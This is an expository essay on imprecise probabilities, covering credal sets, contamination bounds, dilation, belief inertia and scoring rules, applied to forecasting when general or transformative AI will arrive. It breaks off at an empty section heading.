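A forecaster who can't say how probable the evidence is under the catch-all can still work out limits on a hypothesis's probability. After one doubling in six months, the probability of fast growth was between 0.48 and 0.80. She could publish a number from the middle of that range or the range itself. If she publishes the range, her forecast is an *imprecise probability*, a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The philosopher Isaac Levi called this a *credal set*. An event's *lower probability* is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and its *upper probability* is the largest. The statistician Peter Walley developed the theory at length in his 1991 book, *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*.

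The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a credal set to a committee whose members each assign precise probabilities. When evidence comes in, each member applies Bayes' theorem separately, and the lowest and highest results become the new limits of the range. Members who gave the evidence a probability of zero drop out. The limits for an event also fix the limits for its opposite. If the lower probability that a milestone arrives by 2040 is 0.36, the upper probability that it doesn't is 0.64.

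A credal set is a set of probability distributions, which makes it different from a single very wide distribution. Suppose a forecaster is shown two urns, each with 100 marbles that are black or white. The number of black marbles in the first was chosen by a lottery that gave every number from 0 to 100 the same chance. She doesn't know how the second was filled. The contents of the lottery urn are very uncertain, but the probability of drawing a black marble from it is exactly 0.5, and the probability that it holds between 10 and 90 black marbles is 81/101, or about 0.80. For the second urn, she has no reason to exclude any distribution, so her probability of drawing black runs from 0 to 1. An 80% prediction interval of 2029 to 2060 for a milestone is like the range of 10 to 90 black marbles in the lottery urn. It comes from one distribution, and widening it doesn't make it an imprecise probability.

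Ranges can also arise from precise numbers. Suppose general AI by 2040 requires enough computing power, which has a probability of 0.7, and good enough algorithms, which have a probability of 0.6. If the forecaster doesn't know how the two are related, the probability of getting both is at least $0.7 + 0.6 - 1 = 0.3$ and at most 0.6. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.42, which is correct only if the two requirements are independent.

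### A catch-all that may do anything

To continue the running example, let $A$ be general AI by 2040, with a probability of 0.8 under fast growth and 0.1 under the plateau. The evidence $E$ is again the doubling, and it changes the probability of $A$ only by changing the probabilities of the hypotheses. Let $P_0$ be the forecast on the assumption that one of the two named hypotheses is true. Since they have equal priors,

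$$P_0(A) = 0.45, \qquad P_0(E) = 0.375, \qquad P_0(A,E) = 0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.15 = 0.2475.$$

The catch-all has a prior of $e = 0.2$. The forecaster puts no restriction at all on what it implies, so her credal set contains every distribution of the form

$$P = (1-e)\,P_0 + e\,q,$$

where $q$ can be any distribution over the evidence and the milestone. Statisticians call this a contamination class. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, describe $e$ as the amount of error in the base distribution that the analyst considers possible. Sivaganesan (1993), in *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval*, credits Peter Huber with first calculating the range of posterior probabilities for arbitrary contaminations, in 1973.

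Before any evidence, the milestone's probability ranges from $0.8 \times 0.45 = 0.36$ to $0.36 + 0.2 = 0.56$. After the evidence, each member of the set has

$$P(A \mid E) = \frac{(1-e)\,P_0(A,E) + e\,q(A,E)}{(1-e)\,P_0(E) + e\,q(E)}.$$

This is smallest when $q$ makes the evidence certain and the milestone impossible, because the catch-all then adds as much as it can to the denominator and nothing to the numerator. It is largest when $q$ makes both certain. So

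$$\frac{(1-e)\,P_0(A,E)}{(1-e)\,P_0(E)+e} \;\le\; P(A \mid E) \;\le\; \frac{(1-e)\,P_0(A,E)+e}{(1-e)\,P_0(E)+e}.$$

With the numbers above, the limits are $0.198/0.5 \approx 0.40$ and $0.398/0.5 \approx 0.80$. Both rose because a doubling favours fast growth, but the gap between them widened from 0.20 to 0.40. The gap now equals $e$ divided by the denominator, and this quotient is the posterior probability of a catch-all that made the doubling certain. Such a catch-all would gain probability relative to the named hypotheses, because the doubling had an average probability of only 0.375 under them.

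More evidence makes the range wider still. The next table assumes that the measure doubles again and again, with the same likelihoods each time.

| Doublings in a row | Probability under the named hypotheses | Range for general AI by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.36–0.56 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.40–0.80 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.33–0.90 |
| 5 | 0.039 | 0.11–0.97 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.01–0.998 |

The range widens even when a named hypothesis predicts the results well. If the measure doubles in six of the ten periods, exactly as fast growth would lead her to expect, the range is wider still, from 0.002 to 0.9995. This happens because any exact sequence of ten results is improbable, while the unrestricted catch-all always includes a trajectory that made that sequence certain. As the record gets longer, its probability under $P_0$ approaches zero and the range approaches 0 to 1.

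Requiring the credal set to stay close to a good model doesn't necessarily help. In *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) study models that are, by standard measures of distance, as close as desired to the distribution that generates the data. They show that if the data are measured with finite precision, such models may still make the largest possible prediction error after any number of observations. A small change to a distribution can greatly change the probability of a rare record, and Bayes' theorem divides by that probability.

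### Putting a limit on how well the catch-all fits

The forecaster can repair the range by assuming that the catch-all did not predict the evidence better than the best named hypothesis did. If $K$ is the highest likelihood she allows it, $e$ becomes $eK$ everywhere in the bounds after the evidence:

$$\frac{(1-e)\,P_0(A,E)}{(1-e)\,P_0(E)+eK} \;\le\; P(A \mid E) \;\le\; \frac{(1-e)\,P_0(A,E)+eK}{(1-e)\,P_0(E)+eK}.$$

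The doubling had a probability of 0.6 under fast growth, so $K = 0.6$ and the range is from $0.198/0.42 \approx 0.47$ to $0.318/0.42 \approx 0.76$. After ten doublings, the range is 0.53 to 0.87, compared with almost 0 to 1 under the unrestricted catch-all.

The capped range still never gets narrower than it was before the evidence. The best named hypothesis predicts the evidence at least as well as the average of the named hypotheses, so a catch-all that matches the best one can't lose probability. In this example, the width stays between 0.20 and 0.33 whatever the evidence. A forecaster who wants evidence to narrow her range has to cap the catch-all's likelihood below the average, $P_0(E)$, which means claiming that unnamed trajectories predicted the evidence worse than her list did.

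Statisticians who use contamination classes often get a cap on the contamination's likelihood without making a further assumption. In Berger and Berliner's setting, the contamination is another way to spread probability over the same unknown quantity, and every value of that quantity has a known likelihood, so no contamination can fit the data better than the best-fitting value does. *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) gives similar bounds for an analyst who knows the probability of each group of values but not how it is spread within the group. The lower limit for one group combines the lowest likelihood in that group with the highest likelihood in each of the others. But a timeline forecaster's catch-all stands for trajectories missing from her list, so she can't calculate their highest likelihood from a known formula and needs another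 argument for a cap.

Measurement noise supplies one. On METR's original suite, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 0.66 doublings above the steady-growth curve. If the noise is 0.54 doublings for every trajectory, a curve that passes exactly through the measurement is more likely than steady growth by a factor of only

$$\exp\left(\frac{0.66^2}{2 \times 0.54^2}\right) \approx 2.1.$$

No trajectory in the catch-all, however strange, can do better than that on this measurement. But the factors multiply, so after ten measurements that far from the curve, the limit would be about 1,750 to 1. That hardly restricts a catch-all that contains a curve through every point.

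A better argument is that the catch-all's likelihood is an average over many trajectories, some of which made a doubling likely and others unlikely. That average can exceed 0.6 only if the unnamed trajectories, taken together, make a doubling more likely than fast growth does. A forecaster can reasonably deny this if she keeps the catch-all mainly because of unknown obstacles, but not if she keeps it because she expects breakthroughs.

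The cap causes a serious problem when the evidence is surprising. In the earlier example of eightfold growth, a catch-all with a likelihood of 0.8 rose to a probability of 0.62. If the forecaster caps its likelihood at 0.2, the figure for fast growth, its probability can't rise above 0.29, which makes it nearly impossible for her to learn that her list is wrong. It would be more sensible to use the cap only while the named hypotheses pass predictive checks, and to drop it if even the best of them scores much worse than it should.

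She can also restrict the shape of the catch-all. Sivaganesan considers an unknown number, which could be a growth rate, with a bell-shaped prior centred on 0 and a variance of 2. This prior and one measurement with a noise variance of 1 give an interval that contains the number with probability 0.95. He then lets 10% of the prior be wrong, provided that the whole prior keeps a single peak at 0. The last column of the table shows the results when that 10% can take any shape, calculated with the same kind of bound as above.

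| Measurement | Contaminated prior keeps its single peak | Contamination of any shape |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.945–0.951 | 0.86–0.96 |
| 3 | 0.861–0.963 | 0.55–0.97 |

The restriction nearly removes the effect of the contamination when the measurement is close to what the base prior predicts. A measurement of 3 fits the base prior less well, and the range widens about seventeenfold even with the restriction. Requiring a single peak also rules out the case that worries many forecasters, in which growth is either much faster or much slower than now, with little probability in between.

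### Outcomes that nobody can list

So far the forecaster has had to choose $e$ herself. In 1996 Walley proposed a model that gives a probability range for an unseen kind of outcome directly from the number of cases. His example in *Inferences from Multinomial Data* is a bag of marbles whose contents are unknown, including which colours are possible. He argued that the answer should not depend on how an analyst lists the colours.

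The list of colours does affect the probabilities that ordinary methods give. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, points out that a person who treats all possibilities alike will give black a probability of 1/2 if she lists "black" and "not black", but 1/11 if she lists the eleven basic colour words of English. Drawing marbles reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, uses the example of drawing blue, green, blue, blue, green, red. If an analyst adds to these six draws one imaginary marble of each colour on her list, the probability that the next marble is red is $2/9 \approx 0.22$ with three colours and $2/17 \approx 0.12$ with eleven.

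A single prior of this type, a Dirichlet distribution, has two ingredients: the starting probability $t_j$ of each kind of outcome, and a number $s$ that sets how many imaginary observations the starting probabilities are worth. After $N$ observations, of which $n_j$ were of kind $j$, the probability that the next one is of that kind is

$$\frac{n_j + s\,t_j}{N+s}.$$

The *imprecise Dirichlet model* keeps $s$ fixed and lets $t_j$ take any value between 0 and 1. The probability of kind $j$ therefore ranges from $n_j/(N+s)$ to $(n_j+s)/(N+s)$, and the probability of a kind that hasn't occurred ranges from 0 to $s/(N+s)$. These ranges no longer depend on the length of the list. With $s = 1$, the probability of red after Bernard's six marbles is between 1/7 and 2/7, and the probability of a new colour is between 0 and 1/7.

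The forecaster can apply this to her 20 past technology trends, seven of which faded:

| Value of $s$ | Next trend fades | Next trend does something new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33–0.38 | 0–0.05 |
| 2 | 0.32–0.41 | 0–0.09 |
| 5 | 0.28–0.48 | 0–0.20 |

With the Good–Turing method, the probability of something new rose from 0.10 to 0.25 when she split the seven fading trends into four categories, three of which had only one case. The imprecise Dirichlet model gives the same range for something new with or without the split, but it does so by ignoring how varied the cases are. If all 20 trends had turned out differently from one another, most people would expect the next one to be different too, but with $s = 1$ the upper limit on the probability of something new would still be 0.05. Entering every trend twice, which reduced the Good–Turing estimate to zero, would lower this limit to 1/41.

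The forecaster has to choose $s$, because the data don't determine it. It is the number of observations needed to halve the width of the initial 0–1 range, so a larger $s$ means she learns more slowly. Statisticians commonly use 1 or 2. For a yes-or-no question, the range with $s = 2$ always contains the answer from Laplace's rule of succession. With ten kinds of outcome, that rule adds ten imaginary observations, one of each kind, and the range with $s = 2$ may not contain its answer. The choice of $s$ makes little difference with thousands of marbles, but with 20 trends, raising $s$ from 1 to 5 raises the upper limit for something new from about 0.05 to 0.2. A forecaster who finds 0.05 too low for the catch-all has to defend a larger $s$ by judgement, much as she would have to defend $e$.

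Coolen and Augustin's *Learning from multinomial data* offers an alternative that makes no assumption about the number of categories. It also separates a new category that the analyst can describe from one that she can't. For timelines, this distinguishes a trajectory like burst growth, which someone has proposed but nobody has observed, from the trajectories that remain in the catch-all.

If the forecaster takes a range for the catch-all's prior from this model, she needs only its upper end. A larger $e$ lowers the bottom of the contamination range and raises the top, so the range for the largest $e$ contains all the others. With $s = 2$, the largest $e$ is $2/22$, and the range for general AI after one doubling is 0.52 to 0.73, even with no restrictions on the catch-all.

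### When any result makes the range wider

Suppose a forecaster gives each of two measures of AI progress a probability of exactly 0.5 of doubling in the next six months, but has no idea how the two are related. One breakthrough might drive both, or companies might have to choose which to improve. She then learns that the first measure doubled. In some members of her credal set, the second is now certain to double, and in others it is certain not to, so her probability for the second goes from 0.5 to a range of 0 to 1. She would have ended up with the same range if the first measure had not doubled.

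This widening of the range in both directions, whatever the result, is called *dilation*. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman published the first systematic study of it in 1993. In a later paper, they illustrate it with two tosses of a fair coin that may be linked in an unknown way.

The philosopher Roger White thinks dilation shows that something is wrong with imprecise probabilities. He imagines someone who knows nothing about whether a certain statement is true. A friend writes the statement on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, putting the true one on the heads side, and paints over the coin to hide which side is heads. When the coin lands with the statement facing up, her probability that it landed heads dilates from 1/2 to the range 0 to 1. White finds this absurd, since seeing a statement she knows nothing about shouldn't affect her view of the toss. He adds that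 she knew beforehand that her range would be 0 to 1 whichever side came up. By van Fraassen's reflection principle, under which people should match their present beliefs to the ones they expect to have, she should have had that range from the start.

One reply, from the statistician Constantinos Goutis in a published comment on Wasserman and Seidenfeld's paper, is that dilation reveals uncertainty that was already there. He observes that the forecaster may know the probability of each event precisely while knowing very little about their combination. The coin fits his description. Seeing the statement face up would be conclusive evidence of heads if she were sure the statement was true, and of tails if she were sure it was false.

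The reply to the reflection argument is that each member of the credal set satisfies the reflection principle. The two possible results also lead to different sets, even though both sets give heads the range 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that a range alone doesn't adequately summarize an imprecise belief. But dilation still conflicts with I. J. Good's theorem that free information never makes a precise Bayesian's decision worse on average. Some researchers who came across dilation in an expert system suggested not collecting the information that caused it.

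Dilation occurs only when the forecaster is uncertain about the direction of the relation between two events. Suppose she knows that the two measures tend to rise together, and puts the probability of both doubling between 0.3 and 0.4. If the first doubles, her probability that the second doubles moves from 0.5 to between 0.6 and 0.8. If the first does not double, it moves to between 0.2 and 0.4. She loses precision in both cases, but the evidence still moves her probability in a definite direction.

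The same is true of the running example. A doubling moved the range for general AI from 0.36–0.56 to 0.40–0.80, and the absence of a doubling would have moved it to 0.23–0.52. Neither new range contains the original one, so this widening is not dilation. Wasserman and Seidenfeld prove that a contaminated set dilates once $e$ exceeds a threshold, which is lower when the named hypotheses imply a weaker link between the evidence and the event. In this example the threshold is 0.38. With $e = 0.5$, a range of about 0.23–0.73 becomes 0.18–0.91 after a doubling and 0.12–0.74 without one. If a forecaster has a large catch-all, weakly relevant evidence may therefore only widen her range.

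Wasserman and Seidenfeld, following Levi, distinguish two things the range can represent. A person may have a single probability that she hasn't yet worked out exactly, in which case more thought can make it more precise and dilation fades. Or she may have no single probability, so there is no exact value for more thought to find. Wasserman and Seidenfeld advise statisticians not to worry about dilation for now but not to dismiss it either. *Divisive conditioning* (1997) finds that dilation can persist as data accumulate in some models of this kind, so it isn't always a small-sample problem.

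### When no result changes the range

If the set of priors is too large, evidence may not change the range of probabilities, a problem called *belief inertia*. Suppose the forecaster ignores the catch-all and lets the prior of fast growth be anything from 0 to 1. A doubling multiplies the odds of fast growth against the plateau by 4. Her prior odds run from zero to infinity, so multiplying them by 4 leaves the range unchanged, and so does any finite number of doublings.

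Walley answered in his 1991 book that complete ignorance is a trivial state from which people shouldn't expect useful conclusions, but that priors close to it can work well. If the prior probability of fast growth lies between 0.1 and 0.9, one doubling changes the range to 0.31 to 0.97, and three doublings change it to 0.88 to 0.998. The philosopher Susanna Rinard goes further, arguing that a range of 0 to 1 is never a legitimate state of belief.

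The problem is harder to avoid when the forecaster is estimating a rate. The philosopher James Joyce considers a coin of unknown bias. Someone who excludes no view about the bias starts with a range of 0 to 1 for heads on the next toss. After 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, her range is still 0 to 1, because for every probability, some prior is strong enough to yield it even after those tosses. Joyce accepts this result, arguing that if she really knows nothing about the coin, she also doesn't know how the tosses should change her mind.

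Joyce mentions a possible way out for people who don't share his view. They could exclude priors that start out nearly certain of heads or tails, and priors that rule out some interval of biases altogether. Vallinder proves that this doesn't work. Suppose the starting probability of heads must be between 0.1 and 0.9. One permitted prior behaves as if its owner had already seen 5,100 heads in 6,000 tosses. It starts at 0.85, and after the 500 heads in 1,000 tosses it gives

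$$\frac{5{,}100+500}{6{,}000+1{,}000} = 0.8.$$

A prior that gave even more weight to its starting estimate would have moved less, so every value between 0.1 and 0.9 stays in the range, however long the record is.

To make learning possible, the forecaster has to limit the total number of imaginary tosses. Vallinder suggests limiting the ratio of imaginary heads to imaginary tails, but that can't be enough, since it only restricts where a prior starts, and the prior in this example already has a ratio below 6 to 1. The imprecise Dirichlet model limits the total by fixing $s$. It also starts with a range of 0 to 1 for the next toss, but with $s = 2$ the same 1,000 tosses reduce the range to 0.499–0.501.

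The main dispute is over what justifies such a limit. Joyce used sets because he thought a precise probability goes beyond the evidence. Vallinder argues that if a credal set has to include everything compatible with the evidence, inertia affects far more than coins, because the range is 0 to 1 for any claim that the evidence neither proves nor refutes. To avoid this, Joyce would have to exclude some priors without evidence against them, which is what he criticized precise Bayesians for doing. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes the same dilemma. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that inertia does not arise for a large class of credal sets, so the objection applies to particular sets and not to imprecise probability in general.

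Another proposal is to discard members of the set that gave the evidence a very low probability. One drawback, which Vallinder notes, is that the result can depend on the order in which evidence arrives. It can also depend on how the forecaster groups the evidence. Suppose she discards any member that gave the evidence a probability below 0.1. If a member gives each of two doublings a probability of 0.3, she keeps it if she checks after each doubling, but discards it if she checks only once after both, because it gave the pair a probability of 0.09. She could instead keep every member and give each a weight that changes with the evidence. After the 1,000 tosses, she could then have far more confidence in the values near 0.5 than in the rest of the range. Vallinder finds this promising, though nobody has worked out the details.

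A timeline forecaster who excludes stubborn priors goes only modestly beyond the evidence. She already assumes that past measurements are informative about future growth, and a prior that needs thousands of results before it moves is useless to someone who has a dozen. But she can't remove inertia from the catch-all in this way. The probability of general AI by 2040, given that neither named hypothesis is true, ranged from 0 to 1 before the doubling and still does. Evidence can change the catch-all's probability, but narrowing this range requires describing a trajectory well enough to say when the milestone would arrive.

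## Should AI timeline forecasts be published as ranges?

A forecaster can publish a range of dates, such as an 80% prediction interval, or a range of probabilities, such as 0.40 to 0.80 for general AI by 2040 in the running example. With that range of probabilities, she can't say whether her median is before or after 2040, because some distributions in the set put more than half their probability by then and others put less. So an imprecise probability can give her a range of medians, which is different from a range of dates around one median.

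### A range of dates

The philosopher Toby Ord argues for wide prediction intervals in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). He forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away (about 2029 to 2126).

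Some people known for short timelines also give wide intervals. Ord cites a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thinks a policymaker who understood this forecast would conclude that Kokotajlo has no idea when the milestone will arrive. Ord admits this conclusion undersells the forecast but finds it a much better summary than "4 years", which almost everyone would take to mean three to five. Kokotajlo's group has since moved its forecasts earlier.

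Ord's main argument for wide intervals is that experts disagree. In February 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said AI comparable to a country of geniuses would almost certainly arrive by 2030, while Ege Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Someone with a narrow interval must think that equally well-informed people are very unlikely to see the matter more clearly than she does, but Ord says they do half the time. He adds that many of the experts have wide intervals themselves. In a set of leading estimates Epoch AI collected in 2023, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

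Disagreement among experts doesn't by itself determine what kind of range to publish. Suppose three experts give a milestone probabilities of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 by 2035. Ord suggests that mixing the experts' distributions is a reasonable option, which here gives 0.4 if the forecaster weights them equally. If she sees no basis for weights, she could treat the distributions as a credal set and report 0.1 to 0.7. The average depends on whom she asks. If two more experts agree with the first, it rises to 0.52, but the credal set stays the same. Neither method allows for a trajectory that none of the experts has considered.

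Publishing a single year can also make a forecast look wrong once that year arrives. Ord expects some people to treat *AI 2027* as a failed prediction during 2027, although it was presented as an illustration. However, people can coordinate around a single forecast more easily than around a wide interval. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The semiconductor industry used it as a baseline for planning, which helped make it come true. A government preparing for AI has less use for such a target because it needs to be ready for both early and late arrival.

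### Grading an interval

Statisticians can grade prediction intervals with the *interval score*. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome with probability $1-\alpha$, the score is

$$(u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,m,$$

where $m$ is the distance by which the outcome misses the interval, or zero if it falls inside. Lower scores are better. For an 80% interval, $\alpha = 0.2$, so each year of a miss costs as much as ten years of width.

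| 80% interval | Score if the milestone arrives in 2030 | Score if it arrives in 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2051 | 24 | 24 + 10 × 9 = 114 |
| 2028–2034 | 6 | 6 + 10 × 26 = 266 |

The narrow interval scores better if the milestone arrives before late 2035, and the wide one scores better if it arrives later. The score rewards honesty because of how it penalizes width and misses. If a forecaster moves her upper limit one year later, she adds one penalty point for width but avoids ten if the milestone arrives after that year. The move improves her expected score only if she thinks the chance of such a late arrival is above 10%, so her best upper limit is the date after which she thinks the milestone has a 10% chance of arriving. The same reasoning applies to the lower limit.

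Very wide intervals score badly when measured in calendar years. Ord's interval is 97 years wide, so he would score 97 if transformative AI arrived in 2038, his own median. The interval 2028–2034 would score 46, which is better because lower scores are better, even though it misses by four years. A forecaster could instead use the logarithm of the waiting time from 2026. Ord's interval then covers about 5.1 doublings, from 3 years to 100, and the narrow one covers 2 doublings, from 2 years to 8. For the same 2038 arrival, Ord would score 5.1 and the narrow interval 7.9. On either scale, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, but the two scales rank these forecasts in opposite orders, so forecasters should agree on a scale before they know the outcome.

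Nobody can score an interval that ends "some time after 2050", because its width is unspecified. If the milestone hasn't arrived by 2040, people will know that the interval 2027–2051 will score better than 2028–2034, but they won't know either final score. When the milestone does arrive, everyone who forecast it will be scored on the same single outcome. A well-calibrated 80% interval misses one time in five, so a single miss is weak evidence that the forecaster was overconfident.

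Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by publishing probabilities for fixed dates. Ord reads Kokotajlo's distribution as giving a 28% chance of arrival during the current American presidential term, 35% in the next and 13% in the one after. These add up to 28% by January 2029, 63% by January 2033 and 76% by January 2037. People can grade each probability on its date, whether or not the milestone has arrived. The grades will be closely related, because an arrival in 2028 would settle all three at once.

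### Does anybody know the median?

Even a wide prediction interval has an exact median. In a 2025 online discussion of the *AI 2027* model, Anthony DiGiovanni, who has written about unawareness, replied to Eli Lifland by questioning whether forecasters can justify an exact median.

Lifland argued that AGI timelines are important to forecast, and that a forecast covering all the significant factors has to use intuition for several of them. He thought publishing a model was still worthwhile because it improves public understanding and makes the reasoning more transparent than a vague justification would. He pointed out that intelligence analysts, prediction markets and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) often rely on intuitive estimates, and that the results are often useful.

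DiGiovanni accepted the use of intuition, but argued that an intuition is only as reliable as the process that produced it, and that people forecasting radically unprecedented events get little feedback to improve theirs. He described someone who is choosing a median for a model, considers 40 and then 50, and can't find stronger reasons for either. DiGiovanni would include both numbers and everything between them. He would still exclude some values. For example, he thought 2060 was an unreasonable median for AGI, and he trusted that intuition because it drew on what he had learned about timelines and on conservative projections of progress.

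Another participant objected that this meant giving up probabilistic beliefs about unprecedented events, and noted that forecasters had done reasonably well as events became less precedented. DiGiovanni replied that imprecise beliefs are still probabilistic, and that the range should widen gradually as events become less familiar. In his view, past successes show at most that people can forecast some subjects with some precision.

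Lifland agreed that nobody could determine the model's settings precisely, but said this wasn't the deciding issue for him because he valued the work mainly for introducing fairly comprehensive frameworks for thinking about timelines. DiGiovanni then asked whether Lifland accepted imprecise probabilities in principle and was publishing precise ones only as illustrations. DiGiovanni thought that would be misleading.

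They disagreed about how far good forecasting on other questions carries over to AGI. There is little evidence that it does. Sarma and colleagues point out that people who are well calibrated on short-range, clearly defined questions may be badly calibrated on long-range, vague ones. They cite a study of 95 AI timeline predictions in which the experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed. That study mostly covers informal predictions, so it doesn't show that careful modelling is useless. But the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that her median is accurate to within a few years.

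They also disagreed about what a published median means. If Lifland publishes 2030 as the output of a model with certain settings, he is making a claim about the model, and readers can change the settings to see how the date changes. If he publishes it as the date the evidence supports, he implies that he has reasons to prefer it to 2033. The history of his group's model supports DiGiovanni on this second kind of claim. Corrections to the model in December 2025 moved the median by several years, for reasons that a prediction interval from the older model did not account for.

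A range of medians would have warned readers about this, but only if the group had known how wide to make it. The group was unaware of some of the errors, so it could have based the width only on a general sense of how often such models are wrong. An advantage of Lifland's approach is that publishing the model let critics find the errors. Forecasters can combine the two approaches by publishing the model and reporting every median it gives under settings they can't choose between.

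They would also need to explain what the range means. The group's November 2026 figure of 35–65% for top-expert-dominating AI before 2028, for example, could be the spread among people who each have a precise probability, or one imprecise probability that they all accept. Readers need to know which, because more discussion within the group might narrow a spread of opinions without adding any evidence.

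### Turning down a certain gain

Someone who gives a claim a range of probabilities may still have to act on that range. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that there is no good account of how she should do so, and concludes that a perfectly rational person always has precise probabilities. He imagines offering her two bets on a claim $H$, such as "general AI will arrive by 2040", one after the other. She knows in advance that she will be offered both and that her opinion of $H$ will not change between them.

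| | If $H$ is true | If $H$ is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both bets | win $5 | win $5 |

A person with a precise probability takes Bet A if her probability is below 0.6 and Bet B if it is above 0.4. Every number satisfies at least one of these conditions, so she never refuses both bets. If her probability instead runs from 0.1 to 0.8, each bet is favourable under some distributions in her set but not others, so it's natural to say that she may take or refuse either one. She may then refuse both, although taking both would guarantee her $5. She doesn't lose any money, but Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would turn down that gain.

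He considers several ways to prevent this. She could bet using the midpoint of her range, 0.45. But then a ticket that pays $100 if $H$ is true would be worth exactly $45 to her, and if her evidence can't justify a precise probability, it's hard to see how it could justify a precise price. Midpoints can also be inconsistent. If the probabilities of arrival before 2030, in the 2030s and later each range from 0.1 to 0.7, the midpoints add up to 1.2, when they should add up to 1.

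Alternatively, refusing Bet A could narrow her range to 0.6–0.8, after which she would accept Bet B. Elga objects that she would be changing her opinion without new evidence, like someone who becomes confident of rain because she put on a raincoat. She could instead plan to accept Bet B if she refuses Bet A, or follow a rule against refusing both. Elga replies that Bet B has the same consequences whether or not anyone offered her Bet A earlier, so if she cares only about money, it should be equally acceptable either way.

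Several philosophers have tried to answer him. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that his assumptions are too strong and that a person with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*, another reply, examines his principle about such sequences. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that the argument fails if an imprecise probability is vague in the way that "tall" is vague.

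In *Unsharp sharpness*, Sahlin and Weirich defend the rule of choosing the option with the highest minimum expected value. Elga says this rule can also lead someone to refuse both bets. It does if she judges each bet in isolation, but not if she considers her total winnings and looks ahead. With the range 0.1–0.8, Bet A alone has a minimum expected value of −$5. Once she has taken it, however, adding Bet B guarantees her a total of $5, so she would take Bet B too. Since she can foresee this, she takes Bet A. If she had refused Bet A, she would also refuse Bet B, just as she would if nobody had offered her Bet A. Elga's complaint about treating the same bet differently therefore doesn't apply to her.

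Ranges are therefore dangerous when combined with some decision rules, but the worst-case rule with foresight avoids the trap in this example. People still use the argument in debates about unawareness. In July 2026, a forum post with the same title as Elga's paper, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, used it against the view that unawareness leaves altruists with no impartial reason to prefer any action over another.

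### Why a range is hard to score

Under a *strictly proper* scoring rule, a forecaster who reports one probability expects the best score only if she reports what she believes. The interval score gives the same incentive for the limits of a prediction interval. In 2012 Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no continuous scoring rule that gives a single number as its score is strictly proper for lower and upper probabilities.

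*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) proves a similar result for credal sets. To see why it holds, suppose a forecaster's probability for an event runs from 0 to 1. Her set includes certainty that the event will happen and certainty that it won't. For honesty to be at least as good as lying according to every member of her set, reporting "0 to 1" must score at least as well as reporting "0.7" whether or not the event happens. But then someone whose probability is exactly 0.7 loses nothing by reporting "0 to 1", so the scoring rule can't reward that person for telling the truth.

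James Joyce, the philosopher who defended belief inertia, held that a belief is rational because of its accuracy and that beliefs should sometimes be imprecise. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the 2012 theorem to argue that he can't hold both claims.

The philosopher Jason Konek has suggested that the lack of such a rule reflects the nature of imprecision. He proposed a family of rules that, in effect, average the scores of the most and least accurate members of the set. Let the penalty for a precise probability be the square of its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. With a weight $w$ on the most accurate member, the penalty for a range is

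$$w \times (\text{smallest penalty in the range}) + (1-w) \times (\text{largest penalty in the range}).$$

If $w = 0.75$, reporting "0.25 to 0.75" gives a penalty of about 0.19 whatever happens, while reporting "0.5" gives 0.25. So even someone who is sure the probability is exactly 0.5, as with a fair coin, should report the range. At $w = 0.9$ she should report "0.1 to 0.9". The width she reports depends on the weight the scorer chose as well as on her evidence. This makes the rule unsuitable for checking whether forecasters are honest, but Konek has a different aim. In later work he tries to show that for any coherent imprecise belief, some reasonable scoring rule makes it acceptable.

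Singh and colleagues get around the impossibility by involving the person who will use the forecast. This user tells the forecaster how she will turn the range into a decision, and pays the forecaster a share of the result. If she simply averages the two ends, "0.48 to 0.80" and "0.64" lead to the same decision and the same pay. She therefore announces only the odds of using each possible weighting and draws one at random after receiving the report, so each end of the range can affect the pay separately. Singh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, honesty is then the forecaster's only best strategy.

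Those conditions are hard to meet for AI timelines. The decision must be fine-grained enough to differ when the probabilities differ, and a choice between starting a programme and waiting is not. The forecaster must value her own pay with the same weightings, and she may have to wait decades for it. A published forecast also has many readers, who face different decisions and will never agree on one scheme.

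Ranges are hard to score. Forecasters learn from frequent scores, so this is a good reason to ask them for precise probabilities about next year's benchmarks. It's a weaker reason to ask for precise probabilities about general AI in 2040, because nobody can score even a precise forecast that far ahead soon enough to improve it.

### One decision under three rules

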